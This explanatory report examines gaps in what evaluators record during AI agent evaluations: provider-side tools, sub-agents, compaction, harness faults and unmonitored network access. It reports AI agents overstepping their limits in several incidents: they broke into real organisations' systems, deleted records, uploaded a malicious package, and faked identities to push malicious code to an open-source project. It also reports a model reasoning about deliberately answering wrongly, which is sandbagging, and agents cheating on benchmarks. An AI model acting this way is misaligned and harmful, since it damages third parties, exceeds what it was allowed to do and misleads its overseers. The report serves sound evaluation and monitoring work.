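# Blind Spots in What Evaluators Observe During AI Agent Evaluations

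## What an agent evaluation records

An agent is a language model set up to work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web search. An agent evaluation tests what it can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives debugging software and uncovering security flaws as typical tasks. Developers and governments use the scores when deciding whether a system is capable and whether it is safe to release. An agent may work for hours or days, so evaluators judge most runs from a stored record. A blind spot is an event that could change what the result means, but the evaluator did not record it, cannot obtain the record or did not read it.

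### One run, step by step

In an invented example, a Python library for handling dates returns 1 March where it should return 29 February. An evaluator gives an agent a copy of the code, asks it to fix the bug, forbids it to look up the published fix, and keeps twelve tests hidden from it. The agent reads two files, installs a missing package, changes four lines and submits. All twelve hidden tests pass and the score is 1. A run is one such attempt by one agent at one task.

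The model runs on its provider's servers. At each step it receives the instructions and the history so far, and it returns text, often with a request for an action. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log entry for every such exchange. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the reference page for these entries, each one includes the messages sent, the tools available, the settings, the output and any errors. By default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error, because storing all of them takes a lot of space. An evaluator who wants the rest has to turn on full storage beforehand.

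The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. A tool call consists of the structured request and its result. For each tool call, Inspect records the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any truncation.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Installing the missing package there produces one entry, which contains the command, a result code and at most 100 lines of output. The entry has no field for the servers the installer contacted or the other files it changed. An evaluator who needs those facts must collect them some other way.

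The evaluator's software, called the harness, starts the run, hosts the sandbox, records the events and then calls the grader. In this run the grader is the set of hidden tests, which check the code the agent left behind, and the harness records the score. An engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the difference between the outcome, which is the state at the end of the run, and the transcript, which is the stored record of the run. The agent may finish with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the date library, the outcome is a working function. Only the transcript can show how the agent got the four lines right, and only if it contains the relevant steps.

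### Inputs, execution and outputs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the bug report, the rule against looking up the fix, the list of tools, the conditions for stopping and any system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the task). Execution is the loop of model messages, visible reasoning, tool calls, results and errors. Outputs are the submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because a brittle matching rule or an inconsistent model acting as judge can produce a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear-cut.

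How much of this an evaluator needs depends on the question. The execution loop may be enough to see whether the agent did something skilful. The evaluator also needs the complete instructions to decide whether the agent cheated, meaning it reached the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules.

Ordinary logs cover the three parts unevenly. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost all logs contain the sequence of model inputs and outputs, including tool calls. Reasoning is available for some models and setups. A log may also include file operations, network requests and raw calls to the model. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a typical transcript as the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A transcript can include all of these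 without recording network traffic or what was on the disk when the run began.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies of agent logging, concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper therefore measures action coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from record fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Omitting the query and the data lowers the log's fidelity but not its coverage.

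Nian and colleagues also show how a missing field affects whether a rule can be checked. Checking a rule against a record has three possible verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is undecidable however many entries there are. The ban on looking up the published fix is such a rule, because it depends on what the sandbox fetched from outside. A log without network data could not establish compliance, although it might happen to expose a violation if the agent typed the address of the fix into a command.

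### What the agent actually saw

Evaluators often struggle to reconstruct an agent's inputs, which come from several sources. The benchmark's designers write the task, the scaffold adds its own prompt and tool descriptions, and the model provider may add a system prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that these layers overlap, since some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold and some providers build tool calling into their interfaces. In one evaluation they describe, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. If the agent followed the scaffold's prompt, someone who had only the benchmark's prompt would think it had ignored its instructions.

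The inputs also change while the agent works. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long run the scaffold may compact the history, replacing earlier messages with something shorter. The model then acts on a different history from the one a reader scrolls through. Faults in the recording software can also make the log wrong. UK AISI's *Changelog* for Inspect lists a fix, dated 25 October 2026, for a bug that could change logged model inputs and outputs when an agent later edited a message. Before the fix, the log could show a message in a form that the model had never received.

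The agent also sees tool results. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, error messages displayed the full path of the evaluation's files, which included a folder name such as "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues report that this revealed the evaluation context to the model, and that researchers discovered the leak only later. Anyone interpreting a refusal in those runs would want to know whether the agent had reason to think it was being tested.

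### Never recorded, recorded elsewhere, or unread

Blind spots arise in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Some events are never recorded. An Inspect release of 28 October 2026, for example, included a fix to stop agent commands from bypassing the transcript. Evidence that was never captured cannot be recovered later, and the record may not show that anything is missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure alone cannot distinguish a phase of a run that did not happen from one that happened but was not recorded.

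Sometimes a record exists, but the model provider, a partner that hosts the environment, or a security team holds it instead of the evaluator. During one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and the registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour. To see records held by others, the evaluator has to arrange access and may not get it.

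Evaluators also leave their own records unread. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company began reviewing transcripts of evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. A fourth, from January, was found only after Anthropic learned in August that its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access.

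The PyPI upload belongs under two of these headings. The registry's systems reacted to the package within the hour, but Anthropic, which had the transcript of the upload, did not find it until the July review. Whether an event is a blind spot therefore depends on who is observing and when.

Unread records are likely to become more common as runs get longer. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which an agent carried out a machine-learning research project. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them from sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. They use the term "observability envelope" for what an evaluator can reliably see or infer, and they say it depends partly on the people and methods that analyse a transcript. Spot checks are a weak substitute for reading the whole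 transcript because, as CAISI warns, they may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Many evaluators now use a monitor, which is a program (often a language model) that checks transcripts or live activity for specified behaviour. A monitor's usefulness depends on its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects.

### Inflated and masked results

An inflated result is a score that overstates the ability it is taken to measure. A masked result is a score or safety finding that hides an ability, a failure or a harmful action. A single missing fact can produce either.

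In the date library example, the sandbox might have had an internet connection when the evaluator believed it had none. The installation command could then have downloaded a newer release of the library with the bug already fixed, and the agent could have copied its four lines from there. The score of 1 would be inflated because it would measure copying. Or the agent could have written a correct fix itself while the installer downloaded a new version of another package that made the hidden tests crash. The score would then be 0 even though the agent could fix the bug. The agent could also have fixed the bug without copying but posted an unfinished patch to the real project's public page along the way. The tests would pass, but a report that the run caused no harm would be wrong. If the harness records only the installation command and some of its output, the evaluator may be unable to tell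 why the tests passed or failed.

Evaluators have documented scores that overstate an agent's capability and scores that mask it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bugs in real software projects, Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the repair in the project's later history, which the evaluators had left accessible. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises, to learn whether pass rates reflected true capability. One agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another had set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate alone counts all of those attempts as failures. Faulty tasks can also lower scores, as Kirgis and colleagues found in a customer-service benchmark.

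One could object to the word "inflated", since a copied repair serves a user with a broken date library just as well, and getting the job done that way is also a capability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. This seems right for the date library, since the next bug may have no published fix. But the reply also implies that whether a result is inflated depends on what it is used to claim. Under a different rule about outside sources, the same run would be fair evidence of what the agent can do with internet access, as long as the evaluator knew it had that access.

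Records of four parts of a run are especially prone to gaps. Tool calls can go unrecorded, especially calls to provider-side tools, which run on the model company's servers, outside the evaluator's sandbox. Transcripts often omit egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Files and caches can carry state over from one run to the next. The evaluator also may not receive the raw reasoning, the full, unsummarized text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. That text can matter a great deal. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

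| Gap in the record | How it can inflate a result | How it can mask a result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A provider-side search finds the published answer, and the transcript holds only the finished text | A tool breaks, the log omits the error, and the failure looks like a lack of skill |
| Network | The agent downloads a release that already contains the repair | The agent alters a real outside system on its way to an ordinary pass |
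| Carried-over state | A file from an earlier run contains the solution | Leftover changes from an earlier run make the tests fail on a correct repair |
| Reasoning | The agent recalls the answer from a published benchmark, and the evaluator credits problem-solving | The agent plans to answer wrongly, and the low score passes for inability |

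## Tool calls and harness actions missing from the transcript

Some actions in an agent evaluation leave no entry in the transcript, and a few leave an entry that looks like the agent's. Readers tend to treat each tool call as one action and the tool calls together as everything the agent did. That was roughly right when agents made one tool call at a time and the evaluator's own software carried it out. Model companies now run many tools on their own servers, and agents write programs that call tools and hand work to other agents. The scaffold and the harness also perform some actions automatically, without a request from the model.

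### Tools that run on the provider's servers

The evaluator's software handles both the request and the result of an ordinary tool call, so it can log both. A provider-side tool, such as the web search that OpenAI offers with its GPT models, runs on the company's servers. The model requests a search there, reads the results, and may search again, and the evaluator receives a response that covers the whole sequence. The evaluator knows only what the company includes in that response about the intermediate steps.

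According to OpenAI's guide *Web search*, the response has an entry for each search, each page the model opened and each search within a page. A search entry usually includes the queries. The citations in the finished text cover only the most relevant pages. The full list of page addresses is in a separate field, which a developer can request as an extra, along with the output of any Python code the model ran in OpenAI's hosted interpreter. The full list doesn't include the text the model read on those pages.

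If the agent fixing the date library had this tool, it could find the published fix and copy it, which would inflate its score. An evaluator who had not requested the extra fields might have only a correct patch, a citation or two and possibly a query. The sandbox's network log would not show the request, because it went from OpenAI's servers to the website. Any trace outside the response would be in records that OpenAI or the website kept.

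Developers can restrict the search tool to cached and indexed pages. This may do less than an evaluator expects, since a cached copy of the fix is as useful to the agent as a live one. The setting has no effect on the older preview version, which OpenAI still accepts and which always behaves as if it had live access.

Anthropic describes a feature of its search tools in which Claude uses code to filter results before they reach the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Anthropic provides the code execution automatically, so code may run during an evaluation even if the designer never gave the agent a code tool. If the filter discards a passage the agent needed, the agent's failure may look like poor research.

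### Calls made from inside a program

An agent can also use the evaluator's own tools without reasoning between calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model makes 20 separate requests and reads thousands of expense items. With the newer method, it writes one Python script that runs all 20 lookups and prints only the names of those who overspent. The script runs in a container hosted by Anthropic and pauses at each lookup while the evaluator's software receives and answers the request. Claude reads the script's final output but none of the intermediate results.

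When a script calls the evaluator's own tools, the evaluator can still see each call. Anthropic adds a field to each request identifying the script that made it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a close equivalent in JavaScript, where the response contains the program, each call it made to the evaluator's functions and its final result. The evaluator does not receive the computation between the calls.

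The log can therefore contain tool results that the model never received. Suppose the fourteenth lookup returned an obviously fraudulent expense and the script filtered it out. A reader would find the expense in the log and might conclude that Claude had noticed the fraud and not reported it. To avoid that mistake, the reader has to check which calls came from a script and what the script printed.

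Programs can also hide a model's ability. If the evaluator's software takes longer than about four minutes to answer a lookup, Anthropic raises a timeout error inside the script. Claude usually sees the error and tries again, but a script written to skip errors would leave out that employee, and the wrong total would look like a reasoning mistake. A program could also inflate a model's apparent ability by searching hundreds of files, finding an answer key and printing only the answer. The evidence would be in the program's text and the logged calls, and there might be no sign of it in the model's own messages.

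OpenAI narrows the gap by giving these programs no direct network access, no general-purpose file system and no way to start other processes. They can affect outside systems only through tools that the developer has enabled. But the developer can enable tools that OpenAI hosts, such as its shell and code interpreter, and for these the evaluator again depends on what OpenAI returns.

Evaluators can allow only direct calls, which is the default for a developer's own tools at both companies. Whether they should depends on the test. On two web-research benchmarks, Anthropic found that calling tools from code improved performance by 11% on average. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, calling them from code reduced billed input text by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. Allowing only direct calls would make tests like the project-management benchmark easier to review, with little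 effect on the score. On web-research tests, it could lead evaluators to underestimate how well the agent performs in ordinary use.

### One command that starts a script

A single shell command can perform many actions but appear as one transcript entry, even without the provider's involvement. Suppose the agent working on the date library writes a script that tries 300 variations of the faulty line, runs the visible tests on each one and keeps the first that passes. The transcript has one entry for writing the script and another for running it, and the output may be a single line. An evaluator who treats the score as a measure of diagnosis will overestimate the agent's ability, because the agent found the repair by guessing.

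A careful reader could discover this from the script, since the agent wrote it in a tool call. That would not work for a script that came with a package the agent installed or was already in the project. Even with the text, the reader knows what the script could have done but may not know which files it changed or how often it tried. A background process can also keep running after the call that started it returns, so its effects appear next to unrelated later calls.

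Harm is easy to hide this way. A clean-up script may delete far more than its name suggests and finish without printing anything. The changed files and any process or network records are in the sandbox, and they are lost if the evaluator deletes it without saving them. Keeping these traces requires recording activity below the level of tool calls.

### Sub-agents

Sub-agents can do most of the work in a long agent run, as they did in the machine-learning project that Pilditch and colleagues examined. How much of that work an evaluator can read depends heavily on who runs the sub-agents.

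OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a trial feature in which a main agent starts sub-agents on the company's servers. Sub-agents can start others, with no fixed limit on the number of levels or the total number of sub-agents. OpenAI labels each function call with the name of the agent that made it. For each message between agents, the response includes the sender and recipient, but OpenAI encrypts the content. In its sample response, the task the main agent gives to a new sub-agent is encrypted too. Developers cannot get summaries of the models' reasoning while the feature is on.

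Encryption matters most when an evaluator wants to know why something happened. Suppose a sub-agent looks up the published fix for the date library. The search may appear in the log under the sub-agent's name, so the evaluator can tell that the run broke the ban. The main agent may have passed the ban on, left it out or told the sub-agent to ignore it, but the evaluator cannot read the encrypted message that would show which. A readable setting in the sample response offers one clue, because it records how much of the main agent's history the sub-agent inherited. A sub-agent that inherited the full history would have received the ban if it was still there.

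A harness can also discard the sub-agents' work by accident. The first code example in OpenAI's guide keeps only the main agent's final answer, which makes sense for an application that displays an answer to a user. An evaluator who built a harness the same way would save nothing from the sub-agents, even though OpenAI had returned their labelled function calls.

Anthropic's version keeps a fuller record but divides it up. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, each agent has its own thread, and the main event stream is a condensed view of them all. The main stream shows when each sub-agent starts and finishes work, along with events that block progress, such as permission requests. To see the rest, the evaluator has to list the threads and open each one. Because all the agents share a file system, a sub-agent could inflate the result by copying a known solution into a file that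 the coordinating agent later uses. It could also delete data, and an evaluator who read only the main stream might report a harmless run. In both cases, the evidence would be in the sub-agent's thread.

### Shortened outputs and replaced history

Shortening long tool outputs can make an evaluation understate or overstate a model's ability. If the scaffold cuts an output before the model reads it, the model may miss an error message at the end and fail a task it could otherwise have completed. If the harness cuts only the logged copy, the model may have read an answer that reviewers can't see in the log, which inflates the result. Inspect shortens the logged copies in its sandbox entries, so reviewers should compare them with the tool results that Inspect stores separately.

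By default, OpenAI caps the amount of result text that its provider-side search tool returns, and it suggests removing the cap for "evaluation runs that need to inspect many pages". With the cap in place, an evaluator might record that an agent could not find an answer when the agent had only reached the cap.

Compacting the history affects everything the agent does afterwards. OpenAI's server can do this in the middle of a response. When the history passes a set length, the server inserts an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning, removes older material and lets the model continue. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says Claude instead writes a summary on Anthropic's servers, and *Compaction* says the interface then drops every message before the summary. Anthropic's *Context editing*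 describes a related feature that clears old tool results or old reasoning without summarising them.

Compaction does not delete tool calls that the harness has saved, but it leaves the evaluator unsure what the model knew from then on. If the ban on looking up the fix dropped out of the summary, a later search would look like disobedience. If the summary left out an approach that had already failed, the agent might waste hours repeating it, and its low score would understate what it could do with a better summary. Anthropic acknowledges that its default summary can drop something a later turn needs, and lets developers write their own instructions for it. Compaction can also help inflate a result. An answer the agent found early may survive in the summary, and someone who reads only the later steps will see a correct repair with no source.

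How much of the earlier history survives depends on the harness. OpenAI notes that developers can drop the items before the latest compaction to keep their requests small. Those items are still available if the harness saved them when they arrived, but a harness that uses its current request as its log would lose them.

Evaluators may be running compaction without having thought much about it. OpenAI turns it on for every agent when a developer enables sub-agents, even if the developer has not configured it. UK AISI also lets Inspect users hand compaction to the provider, which compresses the conversation into its own format. An evaluator who chooses this for an OpenAI model cannot read part of the model's later input.

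### What the scaffold does on its own

The model or one of its sub-agents triggered nearly all of the actions described so far. But the scaffold is ordinary software, and it can copy files, run commands and add text to the prompt before the model produces any output.

The clearest examples come from *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit by a group called debugml. One involves Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark that uses tests to grade command-line tasks. In 415 of 429 transcripts from an entry called Pilot, the agent read the test files. The files were available because Pilot's setup had uploaded each task's test folder, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*. QuantFlow, the company behind Pilot, told the benchmark's team that the upload was accidental and came from leftover code for its own testing. The team removed the entry and invited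 QuantFlow to resubmit.

The scaffold uploaded those folders without a tool call from the model, and this inflated Pilot's results. The model's later reads of the files were logged, so anyone who opened a few transcripts could have found them.

The audit also found entries whose scaffold supplied answers, but the benchmark's team disputes this finding for one of them, ForgeCode. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by building a file called AGENTS.md, which holds guidance for the model. The audit attributed the answers in that file to the scaffold. According to Terminal-Bench, the agent had in several cases downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. Under the benchmark's rules, the team removes a whole submission if the submitter gave its agent task-specific information, but scores a run as 0 if the agent found the solution online. The team applied the second rule to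 ForgeCode. A transcript that began after the file was complete would not show where the answers came from.

Terminal-Bench lists a case that looks more deliberate. OB-1, an entry from the company OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions in its agent's program file. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier version of the benchmark, and said it had not known this was against the rules. Neither action would need a tool call. The evidence for the stored solutions was in the program file, and a transcript might show only an agent that worked unusually quickly.

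Since these cases, Terminal-Bench has required a transcript for every run that passes, and it uses a language model to look for solutions that exploit a loophole. This should catch cases like Pilot, where the agent read something it should not have. It is less effective against a scaffold that hides the help it gives the agent, because the submitter's own software produces the transcript. The team also runs automatic checks for altered settings and says it relies on the community to detect cheating after the fact. Checking only the runs that pass makes sense for preventing inflated scores on a leaderboard, but it will not find agents that failed because of a fault in the scaffold.

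Transcripts can nevertheless support much of this work. Harbor, which hosts evaluation datasets, has published 1,000 labelled runs from Terminal-Bench 2 for testing language models as judges. Most of the runs were contributed by debugml. Of the 1,000, 469 are labelled as cheating by the scaffold (which Harbor calls the harness), 373 as the agent exploiting the task, 4 as refusals and 154 as clean. Because the set was compiled as examples for judges, these figures do not measure how common cheating is on the benchmark, but they do show that reviewers could label scaffold-level cheating in hundreds of runs.

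Scaffolds are also moving out of the evaluator's control. In *Introducing the Agents API*, OpenAI offers to run the control loop behind Codex, its coding agent, and send the tool calls to a sandbox. A developer who hosts the sandbox can still log the commands that arrive there, but depends on OpenAI to know what the loop adds to the prompt or removes from it. OpenAI publishes the instructions it adds for sub-agents, which developers cannot edit or remove, so an evaluator can at least include those in the record.

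### When the harness alters the record

The evaluator's own software can also make the record wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked the published files of two leaderboards without running any agents. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models with a shared harness and releases the transcripts. Its benchmarks include TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer.

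TAU-bench grades a run by comparing the agent's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. To create the second database, the grader resets the data and carries out the correct actions using the same software that the agent used. That software adds both the agent's and the grader's actions to a single list, which HAL then saved as the actions the agent had taken.

Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list of actions contained the complete reference solution. The extra entries did not change the scores, but they would lead readers to overestimate how much the agent did, most of all in records where it did the least.

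HAL's archives also contain the raw model outputs, so Liu could check each listed action against the requests in those outputs and identify the actions with no matching request. As a check, Liu replayed the stored actions for tasks with at least two substantive reference actions. The full lists reproduced the recorded score in 70% of records, and the lists without the grader's actions did so in 92%. The harness sometimes added a closing message after grading, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. Liu's first audit looked only at the end of each list, so it missed 73 graded runs.

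A second fault in the same benchmark changed the scores themselves. HAL ran nine models with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose one. (It had withdrawn a third scaffold after finding benchmark tasks among its examples.) On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 0.30, 13 points behind Tool-Calling. Because of the fault, this gap alone doesn't show that general-purpose agents do badly on specialised work.

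The harness had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's. TAU-bench calculates a score when the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist tended to send a closing message and exit, and the customer usually did not reply with the stop signal. In those cases the grader never ran, and HAL stored the run as a failure. When Liu scored the ungraded runs under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's score rose to 0.43 and the two scaffolds tied.

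Some of that increase is not evidence of hidden skill. Many of the tasks only require the agent to read the database, and the benchmark passes any run of these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could pass. The comparison is still fair because Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule. Tasks that require a change to the database are better evidence of ability, and on those Generalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found 23 ungraded runs in which the agent had made the required change and passed. These are masked results in the strict sense, because the leaderboard recorded them as failures.

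The effect of the correction varied widely between models. With Generalist, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0.18 to 0.38, while GPT-4.1 went from 0.20 to 0.27. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, so the tie in the pooled scores does not hold for each model. Liu's method is also limited because it checked the database and the required outputs without rerunning the simulated customer. When Liu tested it on Generalist runs that already had a grade, it matched that grade for 84% of them. In almost all the disagreements, it failed runs that the original grader had passed, which suggests that 0.43 is, if anything, slightly low.

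Duplicate entries distorted HAL's costs as well. Its software logged some model calls twice, once in an outer layer of code and once in the layer beneath, and counted both in the total. Of the 134 sets of results with logs, 70 had exactly double the true cost and 46 had the correct cost. One set of airline results was listed at $149.98, which would not have looked suspicious to a reader, but the agent had spent only $74.99.

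On the other leaderboard, for a related benchmark called τ²-bench, the problem arose when Liu regraded old transcripts with newer software. The software failed to recognise how four of the files had been recorded and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It printed warnings as the customer's actions failed, but kept grading and produced scores 59 to 82 points lower than the originals. Because the transcripts had not changed, comparing the old and new scores was enough to show that something was wrong.

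Liu suggests that leaderboards print the share of runs that reached the grader next to each score. Readers would have spotted the problem with Generalist immediately if its entry had read "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". Liu also recommends labelling each action in the mixed-up lists as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's.

Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. HAL now describes Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound and tells users to remove the reference actions before analysing the records. As of 3 November, the archived files were unchanged, and people who had downloaded them before October had copies without the warning.

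## Network access that evaluators did not know about or did not watch

Liu could correct HAL's records because the archive still held the raw model outputs. Evaluators rarely have such a fallback for outgoing network traffic. They can list the servers a command reached only if someone set up a network log before the run, and the log helps only if someone compares it with what the evaluators believe about the sandbox.

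In 2026, Anthropic ran hacking tests in an environment that it wrongly believed had no internet connection. UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet but had not built monitoring to watch what they did there. An evaluator can also permit one service for one purpose, such as a mirror (a substitute copy) of a package registry, and find that the agent can reach much more through it than intended.

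### Connections that the evaluator believed were closed

All the break-ins that Anthropic found in its review of old transcripts happened during capture-the-flag exercises. In these tests, an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The environments came from an outside partner, which Anthropic named as Irregular when it disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic disclosed the fourth on 9 September.

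In every case, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines in Irregular's environment did have access because of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not list the systems in scope or limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is usual in tests of what a model can do.

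Seven runs were involved, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise, whose fictional company had the same name as a real website. When the agents had trouble reaching the simulated target, they found the real company online and attacked it instead. They extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

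The PyPI upload happened in one run of Claude Mythos 5. In the hour or so before PyPI removed the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them, a security company's malware scanner, leaked its credentials, and the agent used those credentials to enter the company's live database. In another run, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

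Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic began the review only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations then known to be affected. It made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

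### Which records existed

The evidence was already in the transcripts, which contained the agents' commands, the replies from real servers and the models' visible reasoning. Network logs existed too, since Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says that testing every possible internet path before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs during the runs would also have helped to expose the problem sooner.

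Of these checks, only the path test would have worked before anything went wrong. An evaluator can find an open connection in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox. Transcript review can find it only if an agent has already used it and left a trace. Transcripts that show no outside access are therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is sealed, because the agents may have solved the exercise without needing to look further.

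Live monitoring would have revealed the problem later than a path test, but probably still in time to stop the harm, at least in the PyPI case. In that run, whose actions Anthropic numbers from 0 to 1,881, the agent reached the real internet at about action 30 and published the first malicious package at around action 1,400. An alert on the first outside connection would have left more than 1,300 actions in which someone could have stopped the run. Anthropic has since tested its new live monitors on the behaviour in these incidents and reports that they catch it reliably. This is encouraging, but the test covers only incidents the monitors' designers already knew about.

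Anthropic also suggests that a different prompt might have helped, either by telling Claude that it did have internet access or by listing the systems in scope. This is plausible, but a different prompt would not have closed the connection, and Anthropic could not have told Claude about access it did not know about. A list of permitted systems would also have let reviewers check each address the agent contacted against it, without having to decide whether a server was real.

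The mistaken belief about the sandbox also limited the search for incidents. Anthropic's first review, done with help from an AI agent, covered the runs in which the company believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The runs it missed, including the January break-in, were found only while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating the incidents. By then the break-in had gone unnoticed for at least six months. With a reliable record of which runs had a connection, the first review would have included the missed runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and looked for signs of internet access in the text, such as public addresses.

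Anthropic's own accounts differ somewhat on what kind of failure this was. In July, the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. In September, after studying more closely what the models had written about their surroundings, it concluded that they had behaved recklessly and reasoned in a biased way. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. The September account makes the network record more important for interpreting the test results, because if a model's description of its surroundings is unreliable, the evaluator needs separate evidence of where the traffic went.

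### Connections left open on purpose

UK AISI knew that Mythos 5 had internet access because it had granted that access deliberately. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) draws the same contrast with Anthropic's own agents, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks built to resemble real ones. In July 2026, it compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran the agents in virtual machines to separate them from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out, but this separation did not protect people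 elsewhere on the internet.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. UK AISI found nothing similar in the remaining 44 runs, which involved five other models.

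Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. The agent created false identities, used one to vouch for its code, and wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names. A timeline from UK AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The institute found no real-world harm but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

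The institute's security team noticed first, on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code the agent had proposed on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines.

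That response was fast, coming within three days of the earliest unsanctioned action, but it depended on some luck. The agent happened to use Tor, which is conspicuous on almost any network. Much of its other activity took place on GitHub, where a general security monitor would have been less likely to flag the traffic because agents have ordinary reasons to download tools there. Without the Tor connection, the agent might have continued until someone read its transcript. UK AISI says that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

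Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was most surprised that UK AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. UK AISI found them less predictable. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also thought models with alignment training would not need to be told to leave real people alone.

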